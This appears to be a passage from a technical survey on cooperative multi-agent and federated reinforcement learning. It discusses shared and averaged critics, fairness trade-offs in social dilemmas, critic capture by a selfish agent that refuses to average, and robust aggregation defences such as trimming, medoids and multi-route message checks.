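A weighted sum of the gradients for individual and collective return is essentially the gradient of a partly shared reward. An agent trained this way keeps 1 − β + β/N of its own reward, which is 75 per cent with the value of β used in Unfair Coins, 47.5 per cent in Cleanup and 40 per cent in Harvest. Sharing rewards therefore explains much of FCGrad's success. The conflict rule changes how agents use the two returns, and its separate effect is the difference between the last row of the table and the row for the weighted sum. With only four runs per method, the smaller differences,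 such as 0.223 against 0.266 in Cleanup, may not be reliable.

### When equal returns reward defection

In Unfair Coins, making the players' returns equal can also lower their total. If both players take only their own coins, then for every 16 coins the green player earns 15 and the red player earns 1. To even this out, the red player has to take green coins. For each one it takes, it gains 1 and the green player loses 3, which is the lost coin plus a penalty of 2. After 3.5 such coins they both have 4.5, and their total has fallen from 16 to 9. Taking the other player's coins is also the selfish behaviour that researchers want to prevent in the original game.

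Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) found in *Fairness over Equality* that demanding equal returns can encourage defection when agents differ. In one version of Harvest, five agents earned 1.5 per apple and five earned 0.5. Under inequity aversion, the low earners were penalised so heavily for falling behind that they stopped moving, and the high earners took the remaining apples. Under social value orientation, which sets a target ratio of earnings, the low earners fired their beams at the high earners because this narrowed the gap.

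Their remedy is to compare agents by where each one's earnings fall between its own recent low and high. An agent that earns 3 in a range from 0 to 4 then counts as better off than one that earns 5 in a range from 0 to 10. With this and two other changes, the targeted attacks disappeared and agents cooperated more.

FCGrad, which Demir and colleagues did not test, also compares raw returns. It gives priority to an agent with a below-average return, whether the return is low because others exploit the agent, because it has fewer opportunities or because it has learned badly. Comparing relative returns in steps 3 and 4 might avoid giving priority in the last two cases, but the theorem about equal returns would then no longer apply.

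### What the agents have to share

An agent can learn V_ind from its own rewards, but V_col depends on every agent's rewards. FCGrad's agents train on local observations and keep separate networks, yet each must know the average reward at every step. SOTO's agents exchange advantages and estimated returns instead. Demir and colleagues reduce this exchange by having agents within sight of one another pass on estimates of how well others are doing, but agents still reveal their own rewards.

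Each agent could keep a private critic for its own return and federate a second, joint-state critic by averaging it with the other agents' copies. The averaged critic would approach the value of the mean reward without agents sharing their individual rewards. With PPO, the agents would also need an averaged estimate of the immediate mean reward, as in Zhang and colleagues' second algorithm. Having both critics would let an agent check whether the group's gain comes at its own expense, which it can't do with a single averaged critic. None of these studies tested this design.

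## Averaging critics when participants face different conditions

Suppose two delivery robots work in different buildings and average their critics. In the first building, a corridor leads to a charging dock, and entering it is worth +10. In the second, a corridor that looks the same to the robot's sensors leads to a flight of stairs, and entering it is worth −10. The averaged value is 0, which is wrong for both robots. If waiting outside is worth 3, the first robot will wait when it should go in. If waiting is worth −2, the second will go in and fall down the stairs.

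If both robots worked in the same building and one gained 10 whenever the other lost 10, an average of 0 would be their mean reward from a single event, like the averaged joint-state values that favoured cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Robots in separate buildings can't help or harm each other, so they have no conflict that averaging could resolve.

### Critics that predict a range of outcomes

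An ordinary critic predicts only the mean return, whereas a distributional critic predicts how likely different returns are, so it can distinguish a safe action from one that usually yields a high return but occasionally a disastrous one. Millard, Alm and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Critic Regularization*, studied what happens when several participants average such critics. Each participant, or client, acted in its own environment, kept its policy and data local, and sent only its critic to a server.

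These critics describe a distribution by its quantiles. With ten quantiles, a critic outputs ten returns in ascending order, each standing for a tenth of the possible outcomes. Suppose that an action earns client A 10 in nine cases out of ten and costs it 100 in the tenth. A's critic outputs −100 once and 10 nine times. The mean is −1, so A should avoid the action if doing nothing is worth 0. For three other clients, the same action always earns 10. Averaging the four critics quantile by quantile changes the lowest one to

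(−100 + 10 + 10 + 10)/4 = −17.5

and leaves the other nine at 10. The averaged critic predicts a moderate loss one time in ten, which is true of no client. Its mean is 7.25, so A now has a reason to take the action. An ordinary critic would make the same error about the mean, but a distributional critic also loses the size of A's worst case, which was the reason for using it.

Millard and colleagues call this blurring mean-smearing. They demonstrated it in a bandit, a single-step task, where each client's rewards fell into several clusters. Averaging the critics' parameters produced clusters that no client had and made extreme outcomes look less likely. Combining the predicted distributions themselves, using a Wasserstein barycentre, preserved the clusters better. For rewards, their version amounts to taking the median of the clients' predictions at each quantile. The median can still leave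 out a rare disaster, since the median of −100, 10, 10 and 10 is 10. Giving more weight to clients with worse outcomes kept more of the bad tail.

### Limiting how far averaging can move a critic

In the full method, the server still averages parameters, and every client starts the next round from the same critic. Each client then limits how far its critic's predictions can move from a private reference. It builds the reference from its own recent critics by taking a weighted median at each quantile, with more weight on the critics that predicted worse outcomes.

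For example, client A's last three critics might put the worst outcome at −100, −90 and −20. The weights grow exponentially with the predicted loss, and might be 0.62, 0.37 and 0.01. The first critic has more than half of the weight, so the reference z is −100. Suppose that, starting from the averaged critic, A's next training step would set the prediction to x = −20. The client first moves only a fraction α of the way from the reference to x, and then caps the remaining change:

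y = z + α(x − z)

new prediction = z + δ · tanh((y − z)/δ)

Tanh leaves small changes almost as they are but never exceeds 1, so the prediction can't move more than δ from the reference. With α = 0.5 and δ = 20, y is −60 and the new prediction is about −81. A client can set a tighter limit on changes towards optimism than on changes towards pessimism.

The actor is also made more cautious by adding a second advantage to the usual one, based on conditional value at risk, which is the average of the worst outcomes. This changes the actor's objective, so its effect has to be separated from the effect of averaging the critics.

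Millard and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy, the critic stays close to its reference if the reference itself moves slowly and the other errors are small. This makes the critic stable but not necessarily accurate. A client whose recent critics were all wrong would keep their errors for longer.

### The gridworld and highway experiments

The first full test had six clients, each with its own simulated warehouse on a 10 × 10 grid. In each warehouse, three agents had to deliver three objects and reach a goal. One cell in a hazard zone was active in every episode, and an agent that entered it had a small chance of setting off a catastrophe. The warehouses differed in layout, the likelihood of the hazard going off and the penalty for a catastrophe. The second test had five clients learning to drive on simulated highways with different amounts of traffic and different target speeds. Each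 result is an average over 30 training runs.

| Method | Gridworld return | Episodes with a catastrophe | Highway return | Episodes with an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate critics | 483 | 3.2% | 23.2 | 81.1% |
| Averaged critics | 555 | 2.4% | 27.8 | 73.6% |
| Averaged critics, cautious actors | 545 | 2.0% | 30.2 | 67.8% |
| As above, with limited changes | 436 | 1.7% | 31.2 | 65.3% |

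Plain averaging made the clients safer in both tests, even though it blurs information about rare disasters. It accounts for about half of the total reduction in catastrophes and accidents. Millard and colleagues attribute the higher returns to more efficient use of data. This probably explains the safety gains too, because a client that has seldom met a hazard can learn from others that have, and in these environments that benefit evidently outweighed the blurring.

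Limiting the changes to the critic reduced catastrophes further in the gridworld but lowered the return by a fifth, to less than clients earned with separate critics. Millard and colleagues point out that the hazard rarely goes off, so a reckless policy can earn more. On the highway, where a driver that crashes loses much of its return, safety and return improved together. The last drop in the crash rate there, from 67.8 to 65.3 per cent, is small enough to be due to chance, and even the safest drivers crashed in most episodes.

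No group combined cautious actors with separate critics, so the experiments can't show whether caution or the limit on changes would have worked as well without sharing.

The experiments in the first two rows of the table isolate the effect of averaging critics, because the clients kept their own rewards and actors. But they don't test selfishness, because the clients acted in separate environments where none could gain at another's expense. A driver that avoided crashes was also protecting its own return.

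### More data, but a common target

Whether averaging helps depends on how much the agents' true values differ compared with the noise in their data. Suppose that each of N agents estimates the value of a state from n observed returns with standard deviation σ. An agent's expected squared error is

σ²/n if it learns alone, and σ²/(nN) + (vᵢ − v̄)² if all the agents average their estimates,

where vᵢ is the true value for agent i and v̄ is the mean of the true values. With ten agents, σ = 10 and 25 returns each, the error is 4 alone and 0.4 plus the squared gap with averaging. Averaging helps any agent whose value lies within about 1.9 of the mean. After 2,500 returns each, it helps only those within about 0.19. Agents may therefore gain from sharing early in training and lose from it later. For the two robots, the squared gap is 100, and no amount of data reduces it.

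Results for federated actor-critic learning have the same two parts. Zhu and Gong (2025), in *Single-Loop Federated Actor-Critic across Heterogeneous Environments*, prove that when all environments are alike, the main error shrinks in proportion to

1/√(NK)

after K rounds. Twice as many agents therefore need half as many rounds to reach the same accuracy, which researchers call a linear speedup. When the environments differ, the bound contains another term, proportional to κ², that further training does not remove. Roughly, κ² measures how strongly the agents' data still pull the critic in different directions once the average pull is zero. At a shared estimate of 0, one robot's data pull towards +10 and the other's towards −10, so κ² is at least 100.

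In simulations of a lunar lander and a balancing pole, adding agents sped up training, while larger differences between the environments lowered the return. The agents averaged their actors as well as their critics, and they shared the goal of maximizing mean return across all environments. Because the method changes the objective as well as the critic, it would be a poor test of the effect of sharing a critic alone.

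Zhu and Gong also criticise earlier work for training agents on an averaged environment that may match none of the real ones, leaving agents little incentive to join. Suppose a command moves one robot left and another right. In the averaged environment, the command moves the robot left or right at random at every step, so no sequence of commands reliably takes it to a given place. Zhu and Gong instead evaluate a policy by drawing one of the real environments and staying in it. This is more realistic, but still produces one policy for everyone.

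The value that averaged critics settle on can also depend on how long agents train between rounds. Suppose the first robot enters the corridor ten times as often as the second. If they average after every small update, the first robot's data have ten times the influence, and the shared value settles at (10 · 10 − 10)/11, about 8.2. If they train for a long time before averaging, their critics reach +10 and −10 each time, and the average is 0. Researchers call this client drift.

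*Convergence Guarantees for Federated SARSA with Local Training and Heterogeneous Agents* (Mangold, Berthier and Moulines, 2025) analyses drift for agents that average their action values and all follow the resulting policy. The agents' environments and rewards may differ. The target is a critic that solves the average of all the agents' learning equations, like the 8.2 in the example. The paper proves a linear speedup towards this target, apart from some smaller terms, whereas an earlier analysis left a lasting bias even when agents averaged after every update. The proof requires a policy that responds only weakly to changes in the critic, so it doesn't cover agents that always choose the action with the highest value.

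*Towards Fast Rates for Federated and Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that a lasting bias can cancel the statistical benefit of working together, and proposes a correction for agents that share a policy. *SCAFFLSA* (2024) corrects drift in shared value functions, but it still fits a single function to approximate all the agents' values at once. Such corrections bring agents closer to the best compromise, but 8.2 is still the wrong value for a robot at the top of the stairs.

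### When different agents still benefit

Andres, Villar-Rodriguez and Del Ser (2022), in *Collaborative Training of Heterogeneous Reinforcement Learning Agents in Environments with Sparse Rewards*, found that two agents with different abilities did much better when they shared a critic. Each agent explored its own copy of a maze and was rewarded only for reaching the target, apart from a curiosity bonus for visiting unfamiliar places. The agents had separate actors, and only one of them could open a door to a short cut. With a single critic trained on both agents' experience, both eventually reached the target in every episode, compared with about 60 to 80 per cent of episodes with separate critics.

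The researchers then doubled the number of maze copies for the agents with separate critics, so that each critic learned from as much experience as the shared one. This did not close the gap. They repeated each method only three times, but the difference was large.

The agents' different abilities mattered only near the door, and in most of the maze both needed to go the same way. The shared critic may still have slowed the discovery of the short cut. The agent that could open the door reached the target in 90 per cent of episodes after about 1,500 episodes, but took about 3,700 to reach it by the short cut in 80 per cent. Andres and colleagues suggest that the other agent's experience had drawn this agent towards the longer route.

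### Shared layers and private outputs

Agents can avoid much of this interference by sharing only part of the critic. Wang, Yang and Su (2026), in *Personalized Multi-Agent Average Reward TD-Learning via Joint Linear Approximation*, write agent i's value estimate as

Vᵢ(s) = φ(s) · Bωᵢ

Here φ(s) is a fixed list of features that describe the state. The matrix B combines them into a small set of more useful features, and ωᵢ is agent i's weights for that set. The agents average B and keep ωᵢ private. For the robots, B could learn to detect the corridor, while one robot gives that feature a weight of +10 and the other −10. This works if the correct critics for all agents can be built from the same small set of features.

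Wang and colleagues tested the method on Acrobot, a simulated two-part arm, with six agents whose arms had different lengths. All six followed the same fixed policy, so only their critics learned. When the agents averaged all their parameters, most of them converged on the wrong value for a chosen starting state. When each agent kept some weights private, the estimates agreed with those of agents that learned alone, and most agents reached them faster.

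A follow-up paper, *Collaborative Yet Personalized Policy Training* (Wang, Yang and Su, 2026), lets each agent also learn its own policy to maximise its own return. It proves that the critic's squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/√(TN) after T rounds with N agents, even though the environments differ. However, this rate assumes that every agent collects N² steps of experience per round. Going from five agents to ten halves the number of rounds needed for the same error bound, but each round is four times as long, so each agent collects twice as much data. The bound therefore shows a saving in communication but not in data. The earlier result for fixed policies is better in its use of data, since it assumes only N steps per round and its main error term shrinks with the total experience of all agents.

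The follow-up's bound for the actors also grows a millionfold when the discount factor rises from 0.9 to 0.99. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this dependence may be stronger than necessary. The current guarantee is weak for tasks with delayed consequences, such as Cleanup.

The experiments used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Six clients had the same robot, but each client's commands to the three joints were swapped and rescaled, so the same command could move different joints for different clients. In one test, three clients used one arrangement and three used another. Compared with clients that trained alone, those that averaged all their parameters earned about 1.5 times as much reward, and those that shared only the lower layers earned twice as much. In the other test, all six arrangements were different. Compared with training alone, clients earned about 30 per cent less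 reward when they averaged all their parameters and 2.6 times as much when they shared only the lower layers.

This is good evidence that full averaging can go from helping to hurting as agents become more different, although each result comes from only three runs. It is weaker evidence about critics in particular, because the fully averaged clients also shared their actors, and the shared lower layers served both actor and critic.

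A simpler approach keeps all parameters separate and mixes only the updates. In Labbi, Mangold and Moulines (2026), *Best of Both Worlds in Federated LSA*, each agent follows

βgᵢ + (1 − β)ḡ

where gᵢ is the change that its own data call for, ḡ is the average of all agents' changes, and β lies between 0 and 1. Once the critics have settled, this sum is zero for every agent. Averaging it over the agents gives ḡ = 0, so each gᵢ must also be zero. Every agent therefore ends up with the critic that fits its own data, however small β is, as long as it isn't zero.

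With a small β, the robots still learn the differences, but more slowly. If both start with an estimate of 0 and use a step size of 0.1 and β = 0.1, their estimates are about 6.3 and −6.3 after 100 updates. Robots learning alone would have nearly reached 10 and −10 by then. If both corridors were worth +10, robots using mixed updates would learn as fast as they would alone, with less noise. Labbi and colleagues prove that agents get a linear speedup when their problems are similar enough, and that the agents don't need to know in advance whether the problems are.

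### How personal critics restore private interests

A method that keeps another building's stairs from affecting a robot's value estimates also keeps the harm a selfish agent does from affecting that agent's estimates. In the prisoner's dilemma, the averaged joint-state critic gives 2.5 when A exploits B and 3 when both cooperate, so A learns to cooperate. Suppose the players now switch to Labbi and colleagues' mixed updates, again with a step size of 0.1 and β = 0.1. A's data move A's estimate for exploiting B from 2.5 towards 5, while B's data move B's estimate for the same outcome towards 0. After 23 updates of this entry, A's estimate passes 3, and exploiting a cooperator becomes A's better choice again.

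Private output layers have the same effect, as with the companies in the simulated carbon market, which went on pursuing their own profits.

Critics can disagree because their agents face different conditions, in which case averaging creates errors, or because the agents want different outcomes from the same event, in which case averaging gives each actor an estimate of the group's interest. Personalisation removes the averaged estimate in both cases. If agents with personal critics earn more, that doesn't show that personal critics are better for the group, because in a social dilemma an agent can also earn more by exploiting others.

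Many real systems involve both causes. Two neighbouring base stations may serve different terrain and also interfere with each other. Their critic could take both stations' terrain as input and return one value for the pair. The inputs would always be in the same order, with no label for the station being evaluated. In principle, the critic could then learn to treat hills and plains differently while still averaging one station's gain with the other's loss. The stations would have to share their local conditions with each other, which gives up some privacy.

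## One self-interested participant who refuses to average

Averaging critics can blend the agents' interests only if every agent averages. Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021), in *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning*, studied a network in which one agent trains on its own reward and sends its critic to the others, but ignores the critics it receives. The other agents' critics converge to that agent's value function, and they learn policies that serve its objective.

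The defector contributes to the shared critic in every round and takes nothing from it, so it is not free-riding, unlike some of the learners in *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025).

### How one critic captures the rest

Suppose five agents each have a critic with a single parameter, and averaging gives equal weight to all five values. Four agents start at 0, and the defector stays at 10. After one round the four are at (0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 10)/5 = 2. After the next they are at (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 10)/5 = 3.6, and then at 4.88. Each round closes a fifth of their remaining gap to 10, so they reach 8.9 after ten rounds and 9.9 after twenty. If the defector had averaged too, all five would have moved to 2 and stayed there.

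A central server would not help. If the defector ignores the server's average and uploads 10 every time, the other agents go through the same values as they would without a server.

The defector has broken the balance condition from Zhang and colleagues' convergence theorem, which requires the weights on each agent's critic to add up to one across the network. Here the defector's critic gets a total weight of 1.8 (1 from itself and 0.2 from each of the others), while every other critic gets 0.8. A partial refusal also pays. If the fifth agent puts a weight of s on its own critic and divides the rest equally among the other four, its share of influence over the final value is

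0.2/(1.2 − s)

This is a fifth when s = 0.2, a third when s = 0.6 and two thirds when s = 0.9.

So far the four honest agents have only averaged. In practice they also keep learning from their own rewards, which pulls them back. Suppose their own data point to a value of 0, and each moves a fraction β of the way there before every exchange. They then settle at

2/(1 − 0.8(1 − β))

With β = 0.1 this is 7.1, and with β = 0.01 it is 9.6. Capture becomes complete only as the step size shrinks to zero. With a constant step size, a large group is much harder to capture. Among 100 agents with β = 0.1, the honest ones settle at about 0.9, which is still nine times the true average of 0.1 but far from 10.

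### What the theorem proves

Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta analyse a discounted version of Zhang and colleagues' second algorithm, in which the agents average both a critic of states and an estimate of the mean reward. The defector runs the same algorithm without the averaging step. With all policies fixed, every agent's critic and reward estimate converge with probability one to what the defector would learn alone from its own reward. The theorem keeps Zhang and colleagues' requirements of linear critics, shrinking step sizes and a connected network, but drops the requirement of balanced weights. It also assumes exactly one defector, which sends the same parameters to all its neighbours.

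The proof first shows that the parameters stay bounded. The defector doesn't use the other agents' parameters, so it converges as an ordinary single learner would. The learning steps shrink over time but the averaging steps don't, so the differences between the agents' parameters disappear. Since the defector doesn't move towards the others, they must all converge to its parameters.

Honest actors learn only from the critic and the reward estimate, so once the defector has captured both, an honest agent's own reward no longer affects its policy. A second theorem shows that the policies then settle where the average update is zero. Figura and colleagues interpret this point as a local optimum of the defector's objective, apart from approximation error.

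The defection therefore switches the reward that trains the honest actors from the team's to the defector's, even though nobody's actual reward changes. If those actors used their own immediate rewards and shared only a critic of states, the defector would control only their estimates of future rewards.

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose A refuses to average and B ends up with A's joint-state values. B's critic now gives 5 for cooperating and 1 for defecting when A defects, and 3 and 0 when A cooperates. B therefore learns to cooperate whatever A does, while A learns to defect and earns 5.

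A could also get 5 by averaging faithfully and training only its own actor selfishly, but capture gives A more power over B when helping A greatly reduces B's reward. If an action gives B −10 and A +1, its value is −4.5 under the averaged critic, so B avoids it, but +1 under A's critic, so B takes it.

With an own-view critic, B would instead apply A's values to its own position, where exploiting a cooperator is worth 5. B would then learn to defect, becoming selfish like A rather than serving A.

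### The grid experiment

Figura and colleagues simulated five agents on a 6 × 6 grid, each with its own destination. An agent's reward was minus its distance from that destination, minus the number of agents it collided with. Every agent could see all five positions and communicate with all the others, and honest agents gave each critic a weight of 1/5. The actors, critics and reward estimates were neural networks with two hidden layers, so the simulation went beyond the linear case the theorem covers. Training lasted 200 episodes of up to 1,000 steps.

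Without a defector, all five agents learned near-optimal policies. With one, the defector learned a near-optimal policy and the other four did badly. In the paper's illustrated example, only the defector reached its destination.

The defector had a reward of the same form as the other agents' and shared the critic it had actually learned, so it did its damage without false data. An agent whose radio could transmit but not receive might do similar damage without selfish intent.

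The experiment is good evidence that one agent can ruin the others' learning, but weaker evidence that it has a reason to. The agent learned a near-optimal policy even when it averaged, so it gained little by refusing, except perhaps speed. The others could do almost nothing to help it apart from staying out of its way. They probably failed because the captured critic assigned no value to reaching their own destinations. In Cleanup, where one agent's work benefits others, a defector could gain much more.

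### Trimming extreme values

One defence is to discard extreme values before averaging. If the four honest agents in the opening example each drop the highest and lowest of the five values, they exclude the 10 and their own values stay at 0.

*Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Figura, Lin and colleagues, 2021) shows that trimming each parameter separately can bias the estimate. In its example, three honest agents receive rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in one state and −3, −2 and −1 in another. They estimate the mean reward with two parameters, one for the first state's reward and one for the difference between the states. A faulty agent keeps sending 5 and −10 for these parameters. Trimming removes these values, but it also removes an honest value from the opposite end, so the remaining values are biased towards the faulty agent's. If the two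 states are equally likely, the estimate for the first state settles at about 3.5, which is above the true mean of 2 and higher than any honest agent's reward.

Their method reduces each neighbour's message to a single number before trimming. Let φ be the features of the current state, vᵢ the receiving agent's critic before the update, ṽⱼ the critic that its neighbour sends and β the step size. The agent computes

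εᵢⱼ = φ · (ṽⱼ − vᵢ) / (β‖φ‖²)

If both agents started the round with the same critic, this is exactly the neighbour's temporal-difference error. The agent drops up to H errors above its own and up to H below it, averages the rest and uses the result to update its critic. It treats the reward estimate the same way. A faulty agent can still send any parameters, but each message now influences the critic through only one number.

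The method tolerates H defectors if the network is (2H + 1)-robust. This means that for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with 2H + 1 or more neighbours outside its group. If all agents can communicate with each other, five agents are enough to tolerate one defector and nine to tolerate two. The defectors may be Byzantine, meaning they can send anything, including different messages to different neighbours. In the 2021 abstract, H is the number of defectors in each agent's neighbourhood, but in the formal assumption it is the number in the whole network. The latter definition is also used in the journal version, Ye, Figura and colleagues (2024), *Resilient Multiagent Reinforcement Learning With Function Approximation*.

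The guarantee is weaker than the one for plain averaging. If the critics are linear and the defectors' policies eventually converge, the critics come to agree and the honest agents' policies approach a neighbourhood of a local optimum for their team. The neighbourhood grows with the differences between the honest agents' rewards. It shrinks to a point if they all receive the same reward, but then they have no conflict for the shared critic to resolve.

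Figura, Lin and colleagues tested a neural-network version on a similar grid with five agents, over 10,000 episodes of 20 steps and five training runs. Without trimming (H = 0), a "greedy" agent that refused to average led the others to serve its own objective, as in the earlier experiment. With H = 1, the others resisted it and successfully pursued their own team's objective. They also withstood an agent that sent constant parameters and one that trained a separate critic to make them fail. When all five agents cooperated, trimming barely affected performance.

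That last result may not hold under stronger conflicts. All five agents had the same kind of task, so the most extreme error could come from a different agent at each step, and trimming might not have excluded any agent for long. If one agent's rewards were always unusual, trimming could permanently remove its influence.

### Choosing the most central critic

*Resilient Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Using Medoid and Soft-medoid Based Aggregation* (Bhowmick, Shabbir and colleagues, 2022) replaces the average with a medoid, the member of a set with the smallest total distance to all the others. If five critics have values of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, their total distances are 16, 13, 12, 13 and 34, so the medoid is 2, while the mean is 3.2. The same rule works for long lists of parameters, where it selects one complete critic instead of assembling a new one from separately trimmed parts.

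The soft medoid is a weighted average in which a critic's weight falls exponentially with its total distance D:

weight ∝ exp(−D/T)

With T = 1, the soft medoid in the example is just under 2, and the critic at 10 has almost no weight. As T grows, the weights become more equal and the result approaches the plain mean.

Both rules keep the combined parameters bounded, however many critics are corrupted, as long as healthy critics form a majority in every healthy agent's neighbourhood, counting the agent itself. This guarantee requires no other condition on the network. However, a bounded critic can still be badly wrong, and the paper's convergence proofs apply only when nobody is attacking the system.

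In the experiments, eight agents each learned the same task in their own copy of the environment. The task was either to make a simulated two-legged robot run or to balance a pendulum. The agents shared their actors as well as their critics. An attacker altered one agent's messages to mislead a neighbour. The medoid performed worse under attack, while the soft medoid performed best both with and without an attack.

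Because the agents were in separate environments, this is evidence about corrupted messages rather than selfish behaviour. Four of the eight agents also had only one neighbour, so they would have had no majority of reliable neighbours if that one had sent corrupted messages.

Hairi, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Hardness of Decentralized Multi-Agent Policy Evaluation under Byzantine Attacks*, tested Krum, a close relative of the medoid that chooses the critic closest to most of the others. Ten agents, two of them malicious, evaluated a fixed random policy for covering a set of landmarks. Under all three attacks in the study, the honest agents using Krum agreed on poor critics. A trimmed mean did better overall, and even under an attack designed to defeat trimming, its error was comparable to that of plain averaging without an attack.

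### Checking messages by a second route

Research on faulty and hostile members has continued. *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories* (2026) cover robust methods for federated learning, including adversarially robust Q-learning. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2026) covers Q-learners in a network. In *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee and Panagou (2026) return to Zhang and colleagues' second algorithm and remove the error that trimming leaves.

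In this method, agents send their critics and reward estimates to their neighbours, who pass them on once. An agent can therefore receive several copies of the same message by different routes. If an attacker can corrupt at most F transmissions per step, the agent accepts a message only when at least r − F identical copies arrive, where r is more than 2F. With F = 1 and r = 3, two matching copies are enough, because the attacker can forge only one.

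Any two agents in the network must have either at least r routes of one or two links between them or at most r − 2F − 1, and the pairs with at least r routes must connect the whole network. Linking r agents to all the others is one way to meet this condition. A computer can check the condition in time that grows with the cube of the number of agents, whereas checking (2F + 1)-robustness is coNP-complete, so no efficient general method is known.

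With linear critics, the agents' estimates then converge to the same values as they would without an attack. Lee and Panagou tested a neural-network version with ten agents that had to form a circle around a landmark. With one or two corrupted links, agents using their method matched the reward of unattacked agents. Agents that used a trimmed mean or the projection method of Figura, Lin and colleagues earned visibly lower rewards, so trimming is not always as harmless as it seemed on the 6 × 6 grid.

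But Lee and Panagou assume that every agent follows the protocol and that only the links are unreliable. A selfish member sends everyone the same critic, so all the copies match and the others accept it. The check confirms who sent the critic, but not whether the sender averaged it with the critics it received. If that member ignores those critics, the others' critics drift towards its own, as in the opening example.

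### Selfish or merely unusual

Trimming and medoids treat a critic as suspect when it is far from the rest, but an honest agent's critic can also be far from the rest because the agent's circumstances or preferences differ. Hairi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always use the messages to distinguish such an agent from a dishonest one.

Their first theorem concerns agents that try to learn the average reward of the honest members when up to f members may be faulty. Suppose that f = 1 and that five agents always receive rewards of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, respectively. The first agent is faulty in one case and the fifth in the other, but the faulty agent still follows the protocol. The three middle agents see the same messages in both cases, so they must learn the same critic. But the honest average is 3.5 in the first case and 2.5 in the second, so any algorithm will be wrong in at least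 one of them.

The second theorem relaxes the goal to any weighted average of the honest members' rewards. Suppose the rewards are 1, 2, 2, 2 and 5. If the fifth agent is faulty, the answer must lie between 1 and 2. If the first is faulty, it must lie between 2 and 5. Since the middle agents can't distinguish the two cases, they must choose 2, which gives the first agent no weight even when it is honest. In general, if there are h honest members, an algorithm that tolerates f faulty ones can't guarantee that more than h − f of the honest members have any influence.

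These results hold even if all agents can communicate with each other. Hairi and colleagues' method uses a trimmed mean and requires at least 3f + 1 agents. They prove that honest agents with one-parameter critics will agree, but the value they agree on may keep changing.

Some defectors can still be detected under the theorems, because refusing to average can leave a trace. Suppose all the honest agents in the opening example are at 2 after the first exchange, and the step size is 0.1. An honest agent whose own data point to 10 would next send 2 + 0.1 × (10 − 2) = 2.8. The defector sends 10 again, which would imply an error of 80 instead of 8. With a step size of 0.01, the implied error would be 800. The shrinking steps that make capture complete therefore also make this kind of refusal easier to notice.

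Agents could reject such messages if they knew the step size, the range of possible rewards and the average from which each neighbour should have started. They would know that average if every agent communicated with every other, but often not in a sparse network. One method in Hairi and colleagues' comparison similarly limits how far a received critic can differ from the receiver's own, but attacks still degraded its results.

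A defector could also avoid detection by sending 2.8. It would then have no more influence than an honest agent with the same reward, so the check would still prevent capture without identifying the defector. The defector could still exaggerate its reward within the plausible range. *Agentic Federated Learning* (2026) describes a similar problem in ordinary federated learning, where participants may overstate the quality of their data to bias the common model towards their own needs.

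No check on messages can expose an agent that averages faithfully and then trains its actor on its own reward, because it reports its critic truthfully and is selfish only in its actions. Figura and colleagues suggest that agents might identify an adversary by monitoring one another's policies, but don't develop a method. Such monitoring would also need to distinguish selfish actions from those of an agent that is still learning.

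In a social dilemma, the member with unusual rewards may be the victim. Suppose an action gives four agents a reward of +1 each and a fifth agent −10. The mean reward is −1.2, so an averaged joint-state critic discourages the action. The medoid of the five rewards is +1, as is the mean after trimming the highest and lowest, so under either defence the four agents can learn to exploit the fifth. In Cleanup, an agent that does all the cleaning while others eat the apples could lose its influence on the critic in the same way. Without trimming, its losses would count in full, but a single defector could control the critic.
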